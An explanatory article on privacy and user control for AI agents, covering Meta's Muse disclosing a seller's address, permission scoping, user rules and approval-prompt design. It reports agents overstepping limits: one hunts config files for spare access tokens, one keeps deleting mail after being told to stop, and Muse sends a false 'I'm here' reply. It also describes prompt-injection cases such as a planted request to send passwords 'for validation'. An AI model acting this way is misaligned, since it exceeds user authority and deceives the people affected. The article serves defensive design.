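# Protecting privacy and user control in deployed AI agents

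## What an AI agent can see and do on a person's behalf

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing and carrying out actions through tools on a person's behalf. People use agents to sort email, book travel, write software, shop and negotiate prices. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, both new in the autumn of 2026, handle everyday errands, while Anthropic's Claude Code runs commands and edits files for programmers. All of them need access to somebody's accounts, files or messages, and some authority to act there. Developers limit that access mainly through permissions, each of which allows an agent to read certain data or take a certain kind of action. Protecting privacy and user control means designing those permissions well, keeping personal data from going where it shouldn't, and letting users follow and correct what an agent does.

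### The keyboard sale

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse, an AI agent Meta had launched that month, deal with the buyers. Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* that within a day Muse had struck a deal, given a stranger Robb's home address and agreed to a pickup, all without Robb's knowledge.

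Robb had made some of this possible himself by granting Muse "always allow" permissions when he first let it into his Marketplace profile. He had also entered his pickup address. KSL's *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, an updated version of the same story, adds that the address was part of a template for answering prospective buyers. Robb says he still expected the agent to check with him before it shared the address or accepted an offer.

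*Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) describes the buyer's visit using a screenshot of Muse's report to Robb. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 pm and messaged several times. At 9:27 an automatic reply from Robb's account said "Yep I'm here!", but nobody came down. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then sent him an apology from Robb's account and offered another day. These times come from the agent's own report, not from the buyer.

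David Singleton of Meta's Muse team said publicly that he had contacted Robb to investigate, and that in similar past reports Meta had consistently found that Muse was following direct instructions and had "correctly asked for permission". Robb replied that Muse had asked him nothing about the sale until the buyer had turned up. Sood (2026) pointed out at the time, in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, that Singleton had not said what happened in Robb's case and that Robb's screenshots could not show that Muse had exceeded its permissions.

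By mid-October, KSL reports, Robb had learned from Meta that his address was disclosed because of the permissions he had granted. That explains the disclosure, but not the message claiming that he was home. It is also unclear whether the same permissions covered accepting the price, which Robb called a lowball, or arranging a meeting at his home. The published accounts don't show what wording Robb saw when he chose "always allow", which is important for deciding who was at fault. Meta acknowledged a second, less ambiguous mistake, in which Muse seemingly suggested to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less for another item than the minimum he had set.

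### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. It acts through tools, which are functions, such as running a search or sending a message, that the surrounding software carries out when the model's output calls for them. A connector lets an agent read or act in an outside account, such as email, a calendar or a shop. Memory is text that the software saves during one step or session and gives back to the model later. SecurityWeek quotes Meta as saying that its Muse agent, once it has a goal, can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for the user.

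These parts work together in a loop. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in language-model agents, describes how the model works out what the goal requires, picks a step, looks at the result and repeats until the job is done. In a sale like Robb's, the loop would run roughly as follows. A buyer's message arrives through the Marketplace connector. The software gives the model that message along with the seller's instructions, the reply template and the conversation so far. The model's output names an action, such as sending a reply with a price. The software checks whether a permission covers the action, carries it out, and feeds the buyer's next message back in. The software can also pause the loop to show the user an approval prompt, which holds up one action until the user allows or refuses it. An "always allow" permission removes that pause, so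 the loop continues whether or not the user is watching.

A chatbot in the older sense had almost none of this. It answered the user's question without accessing outside data or changing anything in the world. The line has blurred, since OpenAI's dots can work inside ChatGPT, but the difference still matters for privacy. Lahjouji and Colaco argue that a chatbot's developer could enforce privacy in one place, by filtering the final answer before the user saw it. That isn't enough for an agent, because personal data can also leave in a search query, in the details passed to a tool, in a message to another agent, or in a saved memory that appears in a later session, possibly to a different user. Robb's address, for example, went out in a message to the buyer, so a filter on what Muse later reported to Robb could not have caught it.

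Two other points in the survey apply to the keyboard sale. Agents often have broader permissions than any one task requires, so a misdirected agent can reach far more than it needs. And as an agent makes more decisions, more places need protection and the user can observe a smaller share of what it does. A simple interface might issue one query that the user could read, while a more autonomous agent writes its own queries, chooses which sources to combine and retrieves more than it shows.

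### Who has a stake

The user wants the errand done, and usually wants to know about it before it brings a stranger to their door. The developer sets the agent's default behavior. It also runs the cloud computers on which agents like Muse operate, so it holds users' data. When an agent works inside a company, the employer or its administrator also has an interest, because the agent may read company business and other employees' conversations. This makes up much of what an agent reads in Slack and Microsoft Teams, both of which dots can join.

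Outside companies have also begun to set terms for agents. Amazon blocked Muse from shopping on its site, as Constantin notes. Apple announced in October 2026 that it would add controls to its Mac operating system because agents were reaching mail, messages and browsing history without users' "full knowledge and understanding". Apple named no developer, but its announcement followed a report by Jason Aten, a columnist at *Inc.*, that Muse had monitored notifications on his Mac, including those from Apple's Messages app, without his permission. Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone replied that the integration is entirely opt-in and that users must separately enable Apple's "Full Disk Access" setting and a Messages connector in Muse. Aten said he had enabled neither. Grantham-Philips does not resolve the disagreement, which, like Robb's case, is about what the user had switched on.

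An agent also affects people who never chose to use one. Some receive its messages. Robb's buyer, for example, waited 23 minutes outside a building because of an arrangement the seller knew nothing about. Others appear in the user's data. Veronica Rivera, who works on cybersecurity and privacy at Georgia Tech, told Grantham-Philips that an agent reading a user's inbox also reads what friends and family sent, "even if they never explicitly agreed to that". Constantin (2026), in *‘An extreme privacy violation’*, relays a Reuters report on internal posts in which Meta staff said Muse had read chats in the encrypted messaging app Signal and had posted bank balances. Meta called these isolated incidents. Staff complaints can't show how common such mishaps are, but a Signal chat always involves someone else, and the user's permission doesn't cover that person.

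### What counts as private

An agent can violate a person's privacy by sharing information that isn't secret. Robb's address wasn't secret, since sellers on Marketplace routinely give their addresses to strangers so that buyers can pick up what they bought. Contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, is more useful here than defining privacy as secrecy. It holds that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. The theory describes any flow by five elements: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is, and under what condition it passes. Changing one element can turn a proper flow into a violation. For example, a doctor may send a patient's diagnosis to another doctor for treatment, but not to the patient's employer.

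| Element | An ordinary sale with pickup | The keyboard sale |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The seller | Muse, writing from Robb's account |
| Recipient | The buyer | The buyer |
| Subject | The seller | Robb |
| Type of information | Home address | Home address |
| Condition of transfer | The seller has accepted the offer and expects a visit | The buyer asked, Muse accepted the offer, and a standing permission covered the reply |

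The recipient, the subject and the type of information all match. The sender differs, but probably few people would object to an agent sharing an address after its user had agreed to the visit. The condition is the problem, because a seller normally gives out an address as part of deciding to let a particular person come at a particular time. The standing permission replaced that decision with one Robb had made in advance about buyers in general.

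Meta could fairly answer that a person who puts an address into a reply template has decided that buyers may have it. Whether that is right depends on what sellers commonly expect, and expectations differ. Someone who leaves sold items on the porch, for example, may be happy for any buyer to have the address. This is a weakness of contextual integrity as an engineering guide. It provides a vocabulary for judging, as Lahjouji and Colaco put it, whether an agent that has permission to share something should share it in a particular case, but somebody still has to find out what the norms are and turn them into rules that software can check. The theory also doesn't cover the false "I'm here" message and the $100 discount, which were failures to act as Robb wanted and would have been failures even if they had revealed nothing about him.

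Data minimisation is a cruder principle and an easier one to build in. It holds that an agent, and the developer behind it, should collect, use and disclose no more personal data than the task needs. Muse needed the listing and a minimum price to haggle, but it did not need the address until there was a pickup to arrange. If Robb had left the address out of the general template and supplied it at that point, Muse could not have sent it early. Limiting data this way makes an agent less convenient, because agents work better with more information about a person, and one that has to come back for each missing fact saves its user less effort. The main reason to accept this inconvenience is that access is hard to reverse later. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Grantham-Philips that an agent with access to a credit card account can take in the whole transaction history within a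 second, and that although the user may cut the access off afterwards, there is "no taking back" what it has already seen.

### What counts as control

User control means being able to limit what the agent may access and do, see what it is doing, stop it, and withdraw access or data it already has.

Robb had a little of each. He set a minimum price, and Muse seemingly went below it. He could see what Muse had done, but only late that night, after the buyer had gone. He could presumably have stopped the sale at any moment if he had known about it. Afterwards he told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him first, and he later disconnected it from most of his apps. These changes protect him in future sales, but the buyer still has the address.

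### Why agents take actions their users don't want

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, based partly on an internal log of incidents. The examples come from programming, but the causes apply just as well to an agent that shops or answers mail.

An agent shows **excess initiative** when it understands the user's goal but goes further in pursuing it than the user would approve. In one incident, an agent met a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens that might work. Anthropic considers this behaviour tricky to catch because it looks like ordinary problem-solving rather than anything hostile, even though it exceeds what the user authorised.

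An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what its action will affect. It might mistake a live database for a test copy and delete records that other people are using.

In **prompt injection**, someone hides instructions in a page, file or message, and the agent that reads them follows them instead of the user's. For example, a file might contain a line telling the reader to send the project's stored passwords to a certain web address "for validation". A person would probably find that odd, but a language model receives the user's request and the planted line as text in the same input, and may act on either. The more an agent reads from strangers, the more chances an attacker has, and a Marketplace seller's agent reads messages from strangers all day.

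An agent could pursue a goal that neither the user nor an attacker gave it. Anthropic wrote that it had not seen this in practice, though it tests every model it releases for this behavior. That statement dates from the Claude 4.6 generation, and newer models have come out since, so it is weak evidence about current agents.

Anthropic's remedy in all four cases is to block the action, and a control that judges the action doesn't need to establish the cause first. The keyboard sale doesn't fit the list neatly, though. The price error and the message that Robb was at home both look like honest mistakes. Accepting the offer was excess initiative if Robb's permissions didn't cover it. But if Meta's explanation is right, the agent sent the address because Robb had granted a broader permission than he understood, which is not one of the four causes.

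## Setting what the agent may reach and do

If Meta's account of the keyboard sale is right, Robb made the decisive choice before any buyer wrote, when he set what Muse could do without asking him. Every agent begins with choices like this. Someone connects accounts and sets what the agent may do in each, and those settings stay in place for tasks nobody has thought of yet. Limits set at this stage have an advantage over most later safeguards because they don't depend on someone noticing a bad action in time. An agent with no access to a bank account can't misuse it, whatever the cause.

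The limit has to be enforced outside the model, though. A safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, cites the incident as evidence that a plain-language instruction isn't necessarily an enforced limit. The model processes such an instruction as more text, whereas ordinary software checks a permission before running a tool.

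### Accounts, folders and actions

Users usually connect an agent that runs errands to their accounts, and a coding agent to a folder. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes each dot as working across "the apps you choose to connect", so the connectors can't reach an account that the user leaves out. It makes sense to connect accounts one at a time, as tasks require them, because each usually gives the agent access to much more than the task needs. An agent that needs one flight confirmation may get the whole inbox, including password resets, medical letters and things other people shared in confidence.

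Within an account, the most useful division is between reading and writing. An agent that can only read a mailbox can't delete mail or write to strangers in the user's name, so read-only access is a reasonable limit for work the user hasn't specifically requested. The background research that dots do is read-only. Read-only access protects data from change but does much less to prevent disclosure. Lahjouji and Colaco pointed out that personal data can leave in a search query, so an agent that reads mail and searches the web could leak a diagnosis even if it isn't allowed to send email.

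How finely a user can divide access depends partly on the service. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets an outside program act in an account without learning the password. The user signs in on the service's own page and agrees to one or more scopes, which are named bundles of actions. The service then gives the program a temporary token that works only for those actions. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) counted 10 scopes for Gmail's 79 actions and 84 for Slack's 247, so Slack's bundles are much smaller on average. Users don't always get to choose among scopes. Zhu and colleagues reported that, as of December 2025, people who connected Gmail or Slack to ChatGPT or Claude approved a predefined set of permissions all at once.

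### One task or standing access

A permission also has a duration. When an agent needs new access, MiniScope, the permission system that Zhu and colleagues built, lets the user allow it once, allow it for the current session, always allow it, or refuse. When the session ends, the software discards every permission the user didn't make permanent.

Standing access saves effort on recurring chores, but it covers people and situations the user couldn't picture when granting it, as Robb found. A sensible compromise is to give standing access for actions that are easy to reverse and affect nobody else, such as adding an event to one's own calendar, and task-by-task access for paying, deleting or writing to someone new. Anthony (2026), in *1Password ties AI agent access to individual tasks*, reports that the password manager has moved in this direction, checking access for each task and giving permissions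 when the task calls for them.

Users can grant a permission at the right time and still leave unclear what they want done with it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which interviewed and surveyed software practitioners, found that they care whether an action matches what they wanted as well as whether the agent had permission for it. It recommends keeping what an agent may do separate from what the user requested, and keeping the limits in place when the agent changes its plan. For example, a user might give an agent general permission to delete files, then ask it to clear out a downloads folder. A "may delete" setting doesn't record that the user requested deletion only in that folder.

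### The user's computer or a separate one

An agent that runs on its user's computer, under the user's login, can often open whatever the user can. That may include a browser signed in to a dozen sites, synced folders, and passwords saved in configuration files. The agent in Anthropic's incident log searched such files for spare access tokens. A separate computer can start out empty. OpenAI gives each dot its own cloud computer, so files on the user's laptop are out of reach unless the user shares them.

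This separation does not protect the accounts a user connects. A dot with permission to delete mail can do as much damage to an inbox from the cloud as from the user's own computer. The documents it works on also end up on the developer's machines, so the user faces less risk from the agent but depends more on the company.

Coding agents often run on the user's machine, because programmers usually want them to work on files already there, and inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks the agent can access. According to Yan, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, combines approval modes and fixed policies with a sandbox that the operating system enforces. Claude Code also supports sandboxing, along with allow, ask and deny rules for particular commands, file paths and web domains.

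A rule about commands works only if the software recognises the command. If the rule blocks the usual command for deleting files, an agent might still write a short script that deletes them. With a sandbox, the operating system blocks the effect instead. It stops any program inside the sandbox from writing outside the project folder, regardless of the command or the reason for it.

The network limit is probably the most valuable part for privacy. An agent that has read a stored password but can't connect to an unknown server has no direct way to send the password there. The limit also gets in the way of programmers, who constantly download libraries and look things up. Zhu and colleagues describe Codex as running low-risk operations automatically and prompting the user to approve high-risk ones, such as network access. Each exception opens a possible way out for data, because any permitted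 site that accepts uploads can receive a password.

An agent can also have its own identity, such as a separate email address or a separate account in a company's systems. *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI* includes agent identity, along with sandboxing, in its design for running agents that stay active over long periods, such as the open-source agent OpenClaw. A separate identity lets other people tell who is writing to them, makes the agent's actions identifiable in logs, and lets the owner close the agent's account without changing personal passwords. Robb's buyer had none of these benefits. For personal errands, however, the agent still needs some form of access to the user's own accounts, such as their inbox and bank account.

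### Keeping passwords from the model

A password in the model's input can turn up later in a log, in saved memory or in a message that a prompt injection draws out. The simplest protection is for other software to handle the password. In *Reading List*, Hutchison (2026) describes how 1Password does this by filling the password straight into the sign-in form after the user approves a request, so the agent never sees it.

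Hutchison likes the design but notes that the agent can keep working in the account once signed in. The product description Hutchison read mentions no controls on what the agent does there. Hiding a password from an agent prevents the agent from passing it on, but doesn't limit what the agent can do in the account.

MiniScope handles both problems when a service accepts requests from outside programs. The agent receives a session token that Gmail does not accept. It sends each request with this token to MiniScope, which checks whether the user's permissions cover the action. If they do, MiniScope attaches the user's real credentials and forwards the request. It can refuse a deletion an hour after allowing a search, even though both use the same login. The check works only if the agent has no other way into the account. An agent that operates a website through a signed-in browser bypasses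 it unless some other software limits what the agent can click.

### Withdrawing access

Access should be as easy to remove as to grant, but overlapping permissions complicate this. *AC4A* (2026), a permission system by Reshabh Sharma and Dan Grossman, keeps separate entries for the permissions a user has granted. Depending on the order the user creates them in, a permission for October's calendar can coexist with another that covers the same dates. Deleting one then leaves the agent able to read October through the other, and *AC4A* makes the user responsible for spotting this.

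A list of grants is therefore a poor guide to what an agent can still reach. Showing the combined result would be more useful, as would a warning when a user deletes an entry but another still covers the same data. MiniScope's session permissions avoid part of the problem because they expire. Its permanent permissions stay until the user finds and changes them in a settings list, much as on a phone.

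### Finding the smallest set of permissions

Most of these choices rest on the principle of least privilege. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) quotes the classic definition, that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The developer of an ordinary program can often work out that set in advance. An agent's job changes with every request, so somebody has to work it out again each time. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, propose having software do part of this work. They ran a user study to identify what influences people's permission decisions, then used those factors to build a machine-learning model that predicts the decisions.

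MiniScope chooses permissions based on the task rather than the user's likely answer. Before acting, the agent submits a plan listing the tool calls it expects to make. MiniScope uses each service's public documentation to identify which permissions authorise which calls, then looks for the combination with the lowest total weight that covers the whole plan. A permission's weight is the number of different calls it authorises, so broad permissions weigh more than narrow ones.

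Suppose a user asks an agent to move a dentist's appointment to a free afternoon. The plan has three calls: find the appointment, look up free times and move the appointment. An imaginary calendar service offers four permissions:

| Permission | Calls it authorises | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| View events | Find an event, read its guest list, open its attachments | 3 |
| Check availability | Look up free times | 1 |
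| Manage events | Find an event, move it, create one, delete one | 4 |
| Full calendar | All seven different calls above, plus share the calendar and delete the calendar | 9 |

Adding together the narrowest permission for each call can give the agent more access than it needs. Here, that method selects View events to find the appointment, Check availability to find free times, and Manage events to move the appointment, at a total cost of 8. Manage events already lets the agent find the appointment, so View events adds only access to guest lists and attachments that are irrelevant to the task.

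MiniScope instead treats the choice as an integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Let V, A, M and F stand for the four permissions in the order of the table, each equal to 1 if the agent gets that permission and 0 if it doesn't. The solver minimises the total cost, 3V + A + 4M + 9F, subject to one condition for each call:

- to find the appointment, V + M + F must be at least 1;
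- to look up free times, A + F must be at least 1;
- to move the appointment, M + F must be at least 1.

The solution with the lowest total sets A (Check availability) and M (Manage events) to 1 and the other two to 0, for a total of 5. Full calendar would also satisfy all three conditions, but with a total of 9. If the user had already granted View events, the solver would fix V at 1 and look for the addition with the lowest total, which would again be Check availability and Manage events.

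Overlaps like this are common in practice. Zhu and colleagues found that 24 of Google Calendar's 37 calls can be authorized by more than one route through its permission structure, and in those cases the shortcut may not give the smallest set. When they had language models choose the permissions, proprietary models reached 70–83% optimality and open-source models reached 20–34%. Newer models would probably do better, but there is little reason to use one when a solver can find the exact answer. MiniScope added at most 7% to the agent's running time. The solver also identified six real connectors that held more permission than they needed.

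Those results come from ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, but a language model wrote the requests. Zhu and colleagues also simulated three months of a person using an agent with Gmail. The user had to confirm something in 18% to 60% of interactions, depending on the kind of person simulated.

The method also helps with some prompt injections. In one example, a user asks an agent to answer the latest email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope determines that the new plan requires permission to delete. The user then sees a request for full access to Gmail, including deletion, and can refuse if they notice that deletion is included. Refusing also stops the reply, because one request covers both calls.

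Even the smallest combination of permissions can allow more than the task needs. In the calendar example, it still lets the agent delete events, because the imaginary service bundles moving with deleting. An attack that stays inside a granted permission, such as sending a message to the wrong person, is not blocked. Counting calls is also a crude way to measure risk, because one call can expose an entire medical history while ten others change the colour of a label. By this count, Google Calendar's permission for reading events ranks as narrower than its permission for reading only events on calendars the user owns, because the first supports fewer kinds of call. Zhu and colleagues say that developers can substitute another measure, but someone would have to decide how much worse one exposure is than another.

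### From a user's rule to an enforced limit

Least privilege limits an agent to the permissions it needs, but users may still object to some of what those permissions allow. Someone might want an agent to pay for groceries but never for clothes, even though both tasks need the same permission. Individual users can cover such cases by setting limits or allowances, called user rules. In dots, these are called Custom Rules, which OpenAI presents as a way for people to set preferences about what a dot does, with a separate check before it acts.

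*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives an example of why applying the same rules to every user isn't enough. A developer might block agents from sending passport details to any website except those of recognised airlines. That rule would frustrate a customer of a small specialist travel agency, and it would be too loose for someone who never wants an agent to share their passport number.

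They reviewed 21 proposed systems from 2024 to 2026 that support user rules, and broke the path from a user's wish to a blocked action into three stages. The user specifies a rule, the software derives an internal version of it, and then something enforces that version while the agent runs. Their categories run roughly from least user control to most:

| Stage | Options |
|---|---|
| Specification | No way to state a rule; plain language; security labels such as "private" and "public"; a choice among fixed options; structured rules; anything, including the user's own code |
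| Derivation | No user input; AI predicts the rule from the request or context; AI translates a rule the user has stated; ordinary software translates it; the software uses the rule exactly as stated |
| Enforcement | No known mechanism; the makers of outside tools handle it; a model judges each action; a model writes checking code for each request; a model writes checking code once, from the rule; ordinary software checks; the user decides in real time |

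A phone-style choice of "always", "once" or "never" can pass through all three stages unchanged, which makes it predictable but not very expressive. At the other extreme, a system called AgentSpec lets users write rules as code, which very few people want to do.

Of the 21 systems, 12 aim to require little effort from the user. Six of these accept rules in plain language, five predict rules from context, and one learns from a limited set of earlier choices. Eleven use formal specifications, which are rules written in a mathematical form that software can analyse. Twelve enforce rules deterministically, so the same action under the same rule always gets the same result. Some of the formal systems use information-flow control, which restricts where labelled data may go.

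Michael and Roesner conclude that none of the 21 systems fully achieves low effort, formal specification and deterministic enforcement together. They consider *AC4A* and Prudentia the closest, but *AC4A* lacks a concrete formalism and Prudentia requires the user to make frequent decisions. FORGE may be an exception, since it appears in their lists of systems with plain-language rules, formal specifications and deterministic enforcement. They don't discuss why it falls short. This may be because FORGE relies on a language model to translate the user's words into formal rules, and that translation is inexact even though the rules are then enforced exactly.

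Formal rules also don't guarantee that the software enforcing them is free of bugs. None of the 21 systems has enforcement code that has been proved correct. Six come with no description of the kinds of attacker or failure they are meant to withstand, which makes it hard to judge whether their enforcement is good enough.

Only six of the systems clearly let users change or revoke permissions later, and two of those allow changes only between sessions. That is a serious omission for an agent that may run for days. Two other systems update their rules when the user allows or denies an action, but the user can't prevent or reverse the update, so a hasty approval could remain in force days later. Commercial agents mostly do better on this point, though not on the other three.

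### Why plain-language rules are hard to enforce

Nearly anyone could write the rule "don't give my address to strangers", and most people would understand it. Software has to turn it into a yes or no for each action, which means deciding whether a buyer who has agreed a price is still a stranger. It also has to recognise an address in whatever form it takes. Muse sent Robb's address in a message, but an agent could also reveal one by filling in a delivery form, sharing a calendar event or attaching a photograph of an envelope. The person who wrote the rule probably never considered most of these.

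One approach is to translate the rule once, before the agent starts. With *AC4A*, a user can write a sentence granting access to July's calendar, and a language model turns it into a formal permission that the user can check and edit before it takes effect. This works well when the sentence refers to things already in the calendar, such as dates. It works less well for ideas like "stranger" or "urgent", which the software can't look up. The software will also enforce any mistake in the translation.

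The alternative is to have a language model interpret the rule each time the agent acts. The model can consider context, such as that the buyer is on the way. But it can give different answers to similar cases, and a prompt injection in the material it reads may influence it. Automated reviewers, which decide on actions in place of the user, work in much the same way.

Yan tested a compromise in which users write rules about consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, and a language model works out which tools have those consequences. The model reads each tool's name, description and list of inputs when the agent discovers the tool, and the software stores the model's labels. When the agent calls a tool, ordinary software applies the matching rule, or the strictest one if several match. If the model was unsure of a label, the software prompts the user.

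Three people independently labelled 120 tools so that Yan could check the model's labels against theirs. On the 100 tools Yan hadn't used to refine the instructions, the model matched the full set of human labels for what a tool does 69% of the time, the main label 90% of the time, and the label for data sensitivity 78% of the time. Yan deliberately included many ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so these figures may understate how well the model would do on an ordinary mix. Even so, a rule against deletion could fail to block a file-deleting tool that has the wrong label. The model also never sees the details of a particular call, so it can label a payment tool as spending money but can't tell a $5 payment from a $5,000 one.

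### Whether users' own rules reduce overreach

Yan also tested whether such rules protect people in practice, using labels that researchers had checked so that the model's mistakes couldn't affect the result. The 113 participants, none of whom had a professional software background, each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had originally asked for.

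Participants first judged two examples from each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Yan divided them into three groups. One group approved or refused every action. In another, a model reviewed each action automatically. The third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category.

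The group with its own rules blocked the smallest share of overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved actions individually (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the group with automatic review (3.2 to 25.8). The completion rate for actions the task required stayed high in all three groups.

People in the rules group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them while the agent was running. They then approved most of the overreach. The group, which must have had 35 people with four rules each, faced 245 overreach actions, and 148 of them (about 60%) went through. Users had approved 133 of these, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

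The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but mostly because five of the 18 actions fell outside all four categories and ran without a prompt whatever the user had chosen. The rules settled only about two actions per person in advance. When Yan included the time people spent setting the rules, the total time they spent intervening wasn't reliably shorter.

Choosing "ask" so often was arguably sensible, because spending, sending and deleting each included both actions the task required and overreach. "Never" would have blocked part of the task, and "allow" would have let the overreach through. Private information was the only category in which every action was overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing the task required there. The experiment is therefore evidence against broad rules like these, and weaker evidence against user rules in general. A rule such as "spend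 up to $50 at shops I've used before" might settle more decisions in advance, but it would be harder to write and enforce.

People who wrote rules beforehand approved more overreach than people who judged every action without rules, which is harder to explain. They may have assumed that their rules had already filtered out the worst requests. The experiment can't confirm this because the three designs differed in several ways and Yan didn't test those differences separately. It was also a simulation, and participants might be more careful with their own money and mail.

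*Janus* examines a wider range of designs, but without human participants. Brigham and colleagues built six permission assistants that involve the user in different ways and tested them in three scenarios with three synthetic responders, programs that stand in for users. They found that user input can significantly strengthen privacy and security and that AI help with decisions can reduce mental effort, but no design was best in every context. One assistant turns a single decision into a broader rule, and Yan notes that in the simulations a rule suited to one case could be a poor fit for a later one.

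An example in *Janus* shows why input from the user is hard to replace. Someone asks a user's agent to forward the details of a family reunion, and perhaps only the user knows whether that person is a relative. A standing rule can't supply that fact, so the agent has to ask. But the benefit measured in *Janus* depends on how its synthetic responders answer, and Yan's human participants often approved things they hadn't asked for. Brigham and colleagues themselves warn that designers must allow for realistic behaviour, including fatigue from answering too many prompts.

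## Deciding when the agent must ask the user

The agent has to ask the user some questions, like the one about the family reunion, but every prompt takes some of the user's attention. Whether a prompt protects anyone depends largely on what it shows and how many prompts the user has already answered.

### What a prompt has to show

Suppose a user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Partway through, an instruction hidden in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has already approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so if the approval prompt shows only this step, the user sees no reason to refuse.

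*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that a prompt to the user needs four things: the user's original restriction, word for word; the exact tool, file and recipient; the combined effect of this action and the earlier steps; and a way to check the evidence. The facts should come from software that records what the agent did, because a misled agent may describe its actions wrongly.

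In a sale like Robb's, "Allow reply to buyer?" would meet none of these requirements. A useful prompt might state that the reply gives the buyer the seller's home address, accepts $60 despite the seller's $70 minimum, and arranges a visit for nine o'clock tonight.

Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions.

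| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

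Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Rearranging the facts may also have helped, but the adjusted difference was a 7.9-percentage-point reduction, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the true effect could be zero. The fullest prompts took about twice as long to answer as the shortest, and people refused slightly more harmless requests. Even with the best design, people approved about one in four harmful requests.

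Most commercial prompts are closer to the top of that table. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production systems and found that the typical prompt shows a raw command on a single line. More informative displays, such as a preview of the changes to a file, are used for rarer kinds of approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files and traced 31 partly to prompts that didn't explain what the user was approving. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

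*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes what a conscientious approver has to keep in mind, including the agent's goal, its plan, what it has done so far and what might go wrong. Few people will work all that out again for the fortieth approval prompt of an afternoon, so the prompt has to supply most of it.

### Grounds for asking

The best reason for an agent to interrupt the user is probably that an action can't be undone. If an agent files an email in the wrong folder, the user can move it back, but they can't recover an email that was permanently deleted. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 76.6% of the 107 software practitioners who answered the permission questions said they more carefully check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Developers can often avoid the need to ask by making the action reversible, for example by having the agent move files to a trash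 folder that empties after 30 days.

Even a small purchase justifies a prompt if the user didn't request it. Of the 34 people in Yan's study who judged every action individually, 22 refused a $12 travel insurance policy and 23 refused a $25 airport lounge pass. A spending limit alone would have allowed both purchases.

Disclosure is another reason to ask the user, because recipients can't be made to forget what they learn. In the same group, 27 of 34 people refused to let the agent post publicly that they were travelling. Reading data can also be a reason to ask. Of the practitioners, 98.1% said they were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, but 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

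An agent should also ask the user before it makes a decision for someone else or reveals something about them, for instance by cancelling a shared booking or passing on a friend's news. The other person won't see the prompt, and the user is an imperfect substitute, but the user usually knows that person and the agent doesn't.

An agent should ask when an instruction has two reasonable readings that lead to different results. Wang and colleagues cite research in which letting agents ask for clarification improved success on programming tasks by up to 74%. They suggest asking before the work starts, when the user is already thinking about the task and one answer may prevent several later interruptions.

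An agent needs to ask about steps beyond the user's literal request less often than it might seem. Thirty of Yan's 34 participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, although the task didn't include the call. A developer who required a prompt for every unrequested step would often annoy users by asking about favours like this.

### Approving a plan or each action

An agent can also present its whole plan and ask for approval once. The user can then judge the aim and the method together before any harm is done, and correcting a plan is easier than correcting finished work. A user who sees only a list of individual commands may never notice that the agent has misunderstood the job.

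Users may approve a plan without reading it closely, and the agent may not follow it. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or skipping past them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to inspect the result or could reverse it. *Waypoint* also cites an analysis of 16,991 runs by programming agents, which often departed from the plans they were given.

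They then built a planning tool that lets developers edit individual parts of a plan, question its assumptions and add tests for the finished work. The 16 developers who tried it reported more control than with the ordinary planning modes of Claude Code and Codex, but their reviews took longer.

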